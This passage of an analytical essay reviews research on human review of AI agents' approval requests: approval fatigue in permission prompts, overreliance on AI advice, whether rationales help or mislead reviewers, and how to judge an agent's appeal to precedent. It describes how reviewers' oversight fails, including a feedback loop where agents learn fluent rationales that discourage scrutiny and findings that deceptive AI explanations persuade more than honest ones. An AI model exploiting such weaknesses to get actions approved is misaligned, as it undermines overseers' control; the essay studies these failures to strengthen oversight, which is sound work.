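The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them closely enough to have an opinion about them. Most people will find a plan easier to judge than a single shell command because it describes the whole job. But the rate doesn't measure how often people catch problems, since a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach.

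Anthropic did not vary the agent's rationale, so the experiment measures inattention, not persuasion. A professional who read the command would normally have seen that it was clearly dangerous. Most who approved it presumably had not read it properly or did not care what happened in a test environment.

People judge requests better when that is their only task. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused nearly half of the violating requests even with the shortest description. But half of the requests they saw were violations, so they had much more reason to be suspicious than a programmer does in ordinary work.

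Inattention also limits how much citing a precedent can raise approval rates. Among reviewers who already approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, citing a past approval could add at most 13.6 percentage points, and after 50 prompts it could add at most about five. A misleading precedent could have a much larger effect on a finance reviewer who carefully reads two discount requests a week. An experiment on precedents that used tired programmers might find no effect because they were already approving nearly everything.

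### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue usually means that people get so many requests that they stop reading what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have named it as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

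"Fatigue" may be only part of the explanation. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and a break would relieve fatigue without changing that expectation. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two effects. The company also doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

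Whatever the cause, asking more often can make review less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer, without testing people. Anthropic's percentages are enough for a rough illustration. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions in a long session:

- If the software asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, and these include six of the harmful ones, a reviewer who blocks 17% stops about 1.0 of them.
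- If it asks about 200 actions, with all ten harmful ones spread evenly among them, a reviewer who blocks 17% in the first 50 and 5% after that stops about 0.8.

In the second case the reviewer answers ten times as many requests and prevents slightly less harm. The result depends on how well the software picks out risky actions. If the 20 had included only four of the harmful ones, asking about everything would have worked better.

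Sometimes reading the approval prompt would not have helped the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). In one prompt, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

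An approval log doesn't show how much thought went into a decision. An agent may therefore cite an approval that someone gave without considering the action, and the next reviewer may defer to it as if it had been carefully considered.

### Why better systems get less checking

People can also pay less attention because the system is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answer for each one. Some recruiters worked without AI. The rest received recommendations from a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them how accurate their system was. The recruiters judged twelve practice applications with feedback, then 32 without feedback, and could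 earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application and followed the advice less often than those with the 85% system. They were also more accurate, both on a simple count of right and wrong decisions and when Dell'Acqua combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence on a ten-point scale, but only the second difference was statistically significant. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect because they were better at improving on weak advice. With perfect advice, they did worse than novices because they overruled it more often.

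Every group with AI did better than the group without it, so the experiment doesn't count against giving people AI advice. It also gives little support for the idea that review always gets worse with repetition. Recruiters spent less time on the second half of the 32 applications than on the first, and their accuracy hardly changed. But they judged fewer cases than Anthropic's busiest testers, and judging was their only task.

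Dell’Acqua's model explains the main result without assuming any tiredness or bias. The machine gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Let p be the share of candidates who are good and a the machine's precision. The chance that a candidate with score s is good is then:

P = s^(a−1) · p / [s^(a−1) · p + (1−s)^(a−1) · (1−p)]

The recruiter can check a candidate herself, which always gives the right answer but costs her effort C, where a correct decision is worth 1. She therefore checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise machine pushes P towards 0 or 1, so she checks fewer candidates. If half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, the model gives these results for a = 2, 3 and 5:

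| Machine's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 75.0% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 10% | 0.7% |

Improving the machine's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% raises the number of wrong decisions by more than half, because the recruiter now accepts the machine's answer for candidates she used to check. Errors fall again only once the machine is much more accurate. The recruiter benefits from every improvement, since the effort she saves matters more to her than the accuracy she loses, but her employer may weigh the two differently. The model assumes that checking never fails, and the error rates would be higher without that assumption.

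The pay an employer must offer to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, as the Wharton business school's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of Wharton, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends the result, showing that the cost grows without limit if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work.

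The reason is easy to see in a simplified case. Let r be the AI's error rate, q the chance that a careful reviewer catches an error, and c what careful review costs her in effort. Being careful changes the final result only when the AI is wrong and she notices, which happens with probability r · q. A bonus B for a correct result is therefore worth the effort only if:

B ≥ c / (r · q)

Suppose a reviewer values the effort of carefully checking a request at 50 cents, and careful checking catches 80% of errors. To make that effort worthwhile, the bonus for a correct result has to be $6.25 per request if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $62.50 if it is wrong 1% of the time and $625 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The company would pay that bonus on almost every request, since the result is almost always correct. It could lower base pay to compensate, but not below zero.

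Few companies pay reviewers by the request, but the same calculation applies to a programmer protecting her own files, with the loss she would suffer in place of the bonus. Checking is hardly ever worth it for a scratch file and nearly always worth it for a production database. If the prompts for both look alike, she may check neither. Wharton's summary makes the related recommendation to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know what to check.

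Both papers model people who weigh effort against reward, and neither provides evidence of how much attention real reviewers give. Professional pride or fear of blame could keep someone reading long after the bonus stops being worth the effort. The cost rises sharply only under certain payment rules, and the later paper designs others that avoid the problem.

### Whether agents weaken their reviewers

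Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while checking plans, tool calls and outputs that arrive faster than she can read them. So she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. She also gets less practice at the work because the agent does it, which makes her worse at spotting mistakes.

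Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves requests as long as the rationale is fluent. Training on those approvals then teaches the agent to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. The training experiments with human and simulated judges make this loop plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not report a case of it.

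The evidence for poor attention in the moment is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting decline in skill, which comes partly from developers' own accounts and early findings from other activities, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which is too short a time to lose a skill.

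However, Claude Code's users reject more than a third of the plans they see, which is evidence against a general loss of critical judgement, even if many of those rejections are matters of taste. Hossain's reviewers also improved when they had better information, which suggests that much of the problem is the information people are given.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this objection. They agree that better tools are necessary but argue that no interface can make up for hours of continuous reviewing or a reviewer's lack of expertise. They add that reading explanations uses the same depleted attention, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. They respond to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a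 plan.

Nobody has yet followed a group of reviewers for long enough to tell whether they miss harmful requests because they are tired or because they have lost the skill of spotting them. A company could test this by planting the same kinds of harmful request just before and just after its reviewers take two weeks off. The reviewers should catch more of them after the break if they had been tired, but not if they had lost the skill.

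## What a written explanation adds to a recommendation

In the flight simulator and mammogram experiments, people accepted a good deal of wrong advice from recommendations that came without an explanation. Several teams have tested what an explanation adds to AI advice, and their results are mixed.

### Empty reasons

People might agree to a request just because it comes with a reason, whatever the reason is. In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested this at a university photocopier, in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. She gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if she had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if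 she had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For small favours the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but the groups were tiny. If the empty reason had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as 9 against 14 about 8% of the time. For large favours the empty reason made no difference. These results are weak support for the claim, often made in popular accounts, that any "because" will do. A request to delete a customer database is presumably more like a large favour, at least for a reviewer who reads it, while the fiftieth routine prompt of the afternoon may be more like a small one.

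Valerie Folkes repeated part of the experiment in 1985 and found that people agreed less readily when the stated reason was within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait. So at least some of them were paying attention to the content of the reason.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With only 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured how people felt about the system, not whether they followed bad advice.

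### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow it more often would have improved their results. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so the participants would have done better by accepting everything it recommended.

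Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and an argument of a sentence or two for the logic questions. People wrote those arguments, including the ones for wrong answers.

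Adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation and confidence figure did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer led people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two changes offset each other in the average. In an approval setting, people would reject fewer actions, both good and bad, without getting better at telling them apart.

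When most requests are sound, overall accuracy can hide a rise in wrongful approvals. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in reviewers' accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of 5.25 points when it is wrong. If an agent's requests are sound 99% of the time, the same gain offsets a loss of 99 points.

The control group also saw the AI's confidence figure, and a low figure is a warning. Some participants said they ignored the AI below a certain level, often around 85%. The experiment therefore shows that explanations added nothing useful when people already had a confidence figure, but not what they would add to a recommendation with no such warning, which is how most approval requests arrive.

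Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people with an explanation did about 5% better than people with only the confidence figure. People working alone were right about most of the reviews the AI got wrong, so participants may have noticed its mistakes and learned to trust it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those given logic questions.

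People's opinions of explanations did not reliably reflect how much the explanations helped. On beer reviews, 70% of participants rated the AI's help as useful when an expert had selected the highlighted phrases and the display adapted to the AI's confidence. With the confidence figure alone, 57% did, but accuracy was not significantly better with the highlights. Similarly, explanations written by language models score well for plausibility and coherence, but *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes them as heuristics for trust rather than aids to decision.

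A newer experiment suggests a much larger effect, but the evidence is inconclusive. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two co-authors found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself fluently and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. They called this a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In August 2026 they revised it, dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). They now conclude that no one kind of support works best for every task. The gap may still be real, but confirming it would take a larger study.

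Explanations can also make people reject more recommendations. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two things formally. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its answer differs from her own:

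γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer)

Some of her losses come from having too high or too low a γ. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, come from following the AI in the wrong cases. Suppose a reviewer initially disagrees with an agent about 100 requests, and the agent is right about 60 of them. If she defers to the agent on 60 requests picked at random, she follows it as often as a perfect reviewer would. But she is right on only 52 requests, 36 where she deferred and 16 where she didn't. A rationale reduces discrimination loss only if it helps her identify the requests where the agent is right.

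### Explanations that show the mistake

Five experiments with 731 people give the best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, or following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

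The highlighted path made no difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers had also expected an improvement in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

A second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). These contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze one word at a time. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. This is some evidence against the idea that people agree more just because an explanation is present, although a list of turns gives them little argument for agreeing.

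The researchers also tried to make the mistake impossible to miss by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. With so few people, the true acceptance rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people don't accept a suggestion they can plainly see is wrong.

Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer in a large maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, they could give up some pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for a highlighted path than for written directions, and more for help with a medium maze than with a small one.

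Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, in which people compare the work of checking a suggestion with the work of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the suggestion. They argue that Bansal's review tasks were too easy for an explanation to save much work, while the arguments for the logic questions were too hard to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos makes the same point about a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the reading.

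Bansal's explanations might have had no benefit because they were too much trouble to check. But in that case, people should have done about as well as they would have without them. Instead, the explanations made people accept more wrong answers, probably because the arguments were convincing.

### When checking a rationale is worth the effort

The incentive calculation for paid reviewers can accommodate both results if r becomes the reviewer's own estimate of the chance of error, and L, her loss from a wrongful approval, replaces the bonus. With q (the chance that checking catches an error) and c (the effort of checking) as before, checking is worth her while if:

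r · q · L ≥ c

A rationale can make a reviewer more or less likely to check a recommendation. Checking becomes more attractive when the rationale points to evidence she can inspect quickly, but a convincing rationale can also make checking seem pointless by lowering her estimate of the chance of error.

Suppose the finance reviewer would suffer the equivalent of $100 in trouble for approving a 20% discount on false grounds, and a careful check would catch 80% of such cases. Searching the incident log for this customer's outages takes effort she values at $8. Following links to the three incident reports takes only $2 worth. These invented figures give four cases:

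| Rationale | Effort to check | Her estimate of the chance of error | What checking is worth | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 | 5% | $4.00 | No |
| Plain, with links | $2 | 5% | $4.00 | Yes |
| Convincing, without links | $8 | 1% | $0.80 | No |
| Convincing, with links | $2 | 1% | $0.80 | No |

In the last case, the agent has made the evidence easy to inspect, but its written explanation has led her to think she doesn't need to inspect it. That may be a mistake, depending on whether the true chance of error is closer to 1% or 5%.

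The maze experiments tested changes in c. To try to keep r fixed, the researchers called the AI's answers "suggestions", gave it no name or personality and did not reveal its accuracy. Bansal's logic arguments probably changed r more than c. Only 2% of the participants sampled on the logic questions said they used the explanations to check the AI, compared with 17% on the review tasks.

A more basic difference is that an agent's rationale can be harder to check than a highlighted path. The maze walls were on the screen, so people could see when an explanation was wrong. If an agent attributes another customer's outages to this account, the reviewer can find the error only in the incident log. The maze result therefore applies best to rationales that direct the reviewer to independent evidence, as some review procedures require.

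A rationale can also help by telling the reviewer something she didn't know. Guo and colleagues note that an explanation derived entirely from the case and the AI's recommendation cannot improve the decisions of a perfectly rational person who already has both. It can only save a real person some work. Bansal's highlighted words were explanations of this kind, since the whole review was already on the screen.

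*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this with a reanalysis of earlier experiments. When people judged whether reviews were positive, most explanations added almost nothing to the information they could already use. When people tried to detect deception, explanations added much more, and all three kinds tested reliably improved their decisions. The finance reviewer has more to gain from an explanation than Bansal's participants did, because she may not know about the outages until the agent mentions them.

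However, people sometimes avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could consult an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. Participants overrode the AI more often if explanations showed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A finance reviewer whose bonus depends on renewals might be similarly reluctant to open an incident report that could stop a deal.

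### A field experiment on screening proposals

The most relevant field evidence comes from MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators make 3,002 decisions on whether to pass 48 real proposals to the next round. Evaluators had no AI in one condition, saw an AI recommendation to pass or fail the proposal in another, and saw the recommendation with a written rationale in the third.

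The design separates the effect of the rationale from that of the recommendation, but successive versions of the paper report different results. In an early draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When the AI gave a rationale, evaluators followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, but no more often on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. The 72 experts were affected about as much as the 156 other evaluators.

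The 2025 version reports that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but the rationales did not improve decisions further.

A 2026 version is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions while recommendations with rationales did not, even though people followed the latter more. The rationales discouraged "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. The standard for a good decision was an expert panel's judgement, and nobody yet knew which projects would succeed.

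The recommendation alone seems to have had most of the influence. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the 2026 version, reports that evaluators shown the AI's recommendations agreed with them about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Evaluators who never saw the recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time. Seeing a recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 21 points, and the rationale added little to the average. Rationales could still have had a sizeable effect on some decisions. A 12-point effect confined to a quarter of the recommendations would raise overall agreement by only three points.

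The difference between objective and subjective criteria probably matters for approval requests as well. The number of outages the customer had is a question of fact, but the finance reviewer has to judge whether three outages justify doubling the usual discount, and she has nothing to check the agent's answer to that against. If the draft's result carries over, she is more likely to defer to the agent's rationale about the discount than about the outages.

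More encouragingly, the draft also reports that when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they saw a rationale. The rationale may have given them a specific claim to check. But evaluators who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view, so checking may not have caused the overrides.

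None of this directly shows that rationales cause wrongful approvals. Their effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection, and the extra mistakes evaluators made were rejections of good proposals. According to Okoone, rationales reduced the number of poor proposals that got through. An agent requesting approval argues for acceptance instead, and in the draft, adding a rationale made no difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a repost of a Computerworld article, reports that evaluators also went along with AI approvals of weak proposals, but doesn't say how much of this was due to the rationales.

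Whether the result would extend to approvals depends on why rejections were different. People may give more weight to bad news than to good news, so a reason to reject should influence them more than a reason to approve. Or they may want a justification for whichever decision is easiest for them. Rejecting a proposal is easier for an evaluator, who then won't have to defend it later. For a programmer in the middle of a job, approving is easier, and a rationale could provide the justification. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because its evaluators had no work of their own that depended on approval.

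### Equal trust in right and wrong answers

Judging a request by its rationale helps reviewers only if rationales for bad requests look worse than rationales for good ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based their rating on.

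Participants named the explanation about 65% of the time. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near tie is less surprising than it looks. People probably leaned on the explanation when they didn't know the subject, so these were the answers they were least able to judge. Over all the questions, right answers scored about 0.4 points higher than wrong ones. On easy questions the gap was 1.3 points, while on hard ones people trusted the wrong answers slightly more. The subject also made a large difference:

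| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that people can follow an argument in logic or law and notice when it fails, but can't check an authoritative statement about medicine in the same way. The business result is the most worrying for the finance reviewer, though she would know far more about her company's discounts than most participants knew about business exams.

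In nearly every subject, citations and statistics raised trust more consistently than any other kind of evidence. Analogies and examples raised it in business, in politics and history, in law and the social sciences, and in mathematics, but made little difference in the natural sciences and medicine. A neutral tone worked better than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues did not test precedent-based rationales, which resemble both citations and examples because they refer to a record and describe a comparable case.

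Every answer in the study came with an explanation, so the study cannot show how much trust people would have had without one. It shows that people often fail to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one, which is a different finding from Bansal's. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a stronger result. In an MIT experiment in which people rated the accuracy of statements, the misleading systems were more persuasive than the honest ones.

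Explanations may worsen professionals' judgments too. DHInsights (2026) describes a Nature Medicine study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions with help from an AI, and reports that adding explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

Fan's participants also had no actions to approve. A rating of 4.5 is just above the middle of the scale, and someone who gave it might still refuse to act on the answer, especially with a company's money. On the other hand, three quarters of the answers participants saw were wrong, and their average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. A reviewer whose agent is nearly always right would have much less reason to become suspicious.

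## What a cited precedent can and cannot show

Since people often fail to tell a good explanation from a bad one, it helps to know what would make an appeal to precedent a good one. Suppose the sales agent tells the finance reviewer that a vice president approved a 20% discount after a similar run of outages, and that the customer then renewed. That sentence combines three claims:

- someone with authority allowed this before
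- it turned out well
- the company should treat like cases alike, so this customer should get the same discount

An agent that cites a past discount to justify a new one may be claiming that the earlier discount was properly approved, that it turned out well, and that the two cases are alike. Each claim needs different evidence. A decision record can show who approved the discount, but checking the outcome requires knowing what happened afterwards, and checking the similarity requires comparing the two customers. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a vice president may have approved a discount for a customer who left anyway, or a junior account manager may have saved an account with a discount he had no authority to offer.

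Even if a customer renewed after a 20% discount, the renewal doesn't show that the full discount was necessary. If the customer would have renewed at 10%, the company gave up the other ten percentage points for nothing.

### What an earlier approval proves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority that an earlier decision can have. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances behind it, such as who made it and what evidence they had, are good reasons to think it correct. It has practical authority if later decision-makers must follow it because of where it came from, as lower courts must follow the decisions of higher courts.

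The vice president's approval probably has little practical authority over later cases, because the company's policy requires someone to approve each exception. It would have more if she had announced a rule for every customer with three outages. Institutions also sometimes make a decision on the condition that it sets no precedent, and an agent may find the decision without finding that condition.

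The approval's theoretical authority depends on how she decided. It is decent evidence that 20% was reasonable if she spent an hour on the question with the account team, but almost no evidence if she clicked "approve" between meetings.

Lawyers disagree about whether they may use this kind of argument in court. Barzun (2013), in *Impeaching Precedent*, discusses the suggestion that the US Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on the Affordable Care Act was largely due to political or institutional reasons. Randy Barnett, a law professor who had worked for the challengers, told the press that if this was true, it reduced the ruling's value as a precedent. Barzun asks whether Barnett would, or should, say so in a brief to the same court. A finance reviewer doesn't have this difficulty and can ask the vice president directly about her reasons.

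A binding precedent constrains even a decision-maker who disagrees with it, as Schauer (2007) points out in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*. *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (Capps, 2026) describes respecting a precedent roughly as pretending that its ruling is true and asking what else one would then believe. A finance reviewer who treated the earlier approval this way would reason as if three outages justified 20%, whatever she thought. That may be right for a judge, but it makes little sense for someone whose job is to catch mistakes, unless the company has decided that earlier approvals bind her.

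### The case for following precedent

Fairness is still one good reason to give past decisions some weight. If two customers suffered the same outages under the same contract, it seems unfair to give only one of them 20% off. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." If the first discount was a mistake, fairness does not entitle the second customer to the same discount.

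The fairness argument works best when several answers would have been acceptable. The company's policy doesn't specify whether three outages deserve a 15% or 20% discount. Once the company has given one customer 20%, it has a reason to give the next one 20% too, even if nobody knows how the first discount turned out.

Predictability is another reason to follow precedent. If finance usually follows its earlier decisions, sales staff can work out what they may offer without asking each time. An occasional bad decision doesn't remove this benefit, so predictability can justify following some precedents that were wrong. How many it can justify depends on how much harm they do.

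People also argue that past decisions should be followed because others expect it, though this argument can be circular. An expectation counts only if there is already a practice of following past decisions or some other good reason to follow them. For example, a company that orders stationery from a supplier in January does not owe it another order in June. In the discount case, the customer presumably does not even know what the other customer got.

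Finally, precedent saves effort. In private life, people use a past decision as a shortcut to the right answer and think again when they have doubts. That is probably the most sensible approach for a reviewer too, though it is better suited to approving a routine $200 bill than a database deletion.

All of this depends on the cases being alike. Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that "treat like cases alike" is close to an empty rule until someone says which similarities count. Knives are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. Two customers with three outages each are alike if the discount compensates for lost service. If the discount is meant to keep customers from leaving, whether each customer could switch to another provider matters more than the number of outages.

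### Walton's critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common forms of argument and paired each with questions that test it. Walton (2010), in *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy*, sets out the argument from precedent roughly as follows:

1. Someone has already decided an earlier case.
2. That decision applied a certain rule and reached a certain finding.
3. Nobody has yet decided the new case.
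4. The new case resembles the earlier one in the respects that matter.
5. So the same rule should apply to the new case and produce the same finding.

It rests on a simpler argument from analogy: the two cases are similar, so what is true of the earlier one is true of the new one. Walton treats both arguments as defeasible, meaning that they give some support to their conclusions but further facts can defeat them. Three critical questions go with the argument from analogy.

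| Walton's question, paraphrased | What might turn up in the discount request |
|---|---|
| Do the cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison? | The earlier customer signed for three years, and this one wants a single year. |
| Is the claim about the earlier case true? | The vice president approved 20% off one month's bill, not off the whole contract. |
| Did a similar case go the other way? | Finance refused 20% to two other customers who also had three outages. |

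The reviewer can answer the first two questions by opening the old record. To answer the third, she needs cases the agent did not mention, so she has to search for them herself or rely on the agent's search.

Surface similarity can mislead people about whether a past case is relevant. Walton's main example is a lawsuit over a valuable baseball that Barry Bonds hit into the stands in 2001. One fan had the ball partly in his glove when a crowd knocked him down, and another fan picked it up. Law professors advising the court compared the dispute to old cases about people who had chased a fox, netted fish or harpooned a whale that someone else ended up with. The objects differ, but the events follow the same sequence: one person tries to catch something, something interferes, and another person gets it. (The judge gave each fan an equal share.) A search by similar wording can make the opposite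 mistake and match cases that are alike only in how they read. Walton warns that a striking resemblance can lead people to ignore other relevant evidence.

Larson and Morrison (2023), in *Reconceiving Argument Schemes as Descriptive and Practically Normative*, add tests that American lawyers use. Two of them suit approval requests well: the earlier decision must not have been wrong, and if it came from another jurisdiction, there must be no reason to decide differently here. Under the second test, a discount that a company's Canadian office approved under its own policy would be a weak precedent for the finance team in Texas.

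In 55 court opinions on copyright and 144 of the lawyers' briefs behind them, lawyers and judges used an earlier case as an example 2,146 times. Only 11% of those uses included even an arguable statement of why the shared facts mattered. So an agent that cites a case without explaining its relevance is doing what these lawyers and judges usually did.

But in court, opposing lawyers and judges can challenge the comparison to a past case, a safeguard that approval requests normally lack. In a smaller sample, 44% of opposing lawyers' replies and 56% of judges' responses pointed to a relevant difference between the cases. In HYPO, an early computer program for legal reasoning that Walton describes, one side likewise cites a case, the other distinguishes it or offers a counterexample, and the first side answers.

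Under 10% of the opposing lawyers' replies cited a conflicting precedent, and none of the judges' responses in the sample did. Conflicting cases may be harder to find than differences between cases, or there may have been few to find. Either way, this suggests that even trained readers mostly examine the case they are shown and seldom bring up others that nobody cited.

### Forty runs without a failure

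A reviewer can use critical questions to expose a bad argument, but not to decide how strongly to believe a good one. Lumer objects in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* that many of the schemes do not reliably lead to true beliefs. Probability gives a more exact answer for the claim that an action turned out well before.

Suppose an agent asks to run a database clean-up and reports that it has run the same clean-up 40 times without a failure. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a precise sense in which this is good news. Any reviewer who was not already certain how reliable the system is should think it more reliable after a period without failure, by an amount that depends on the number of runs.

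If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 40 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^40. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

Any failure rate above 7.2% would produce a record this clean less than one time in twenty. The same formula gives bounds for other records:

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
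| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. An agent that says "It worked last time" is citing a single run, the first row of the table, which rules out almost no possible failure rates.

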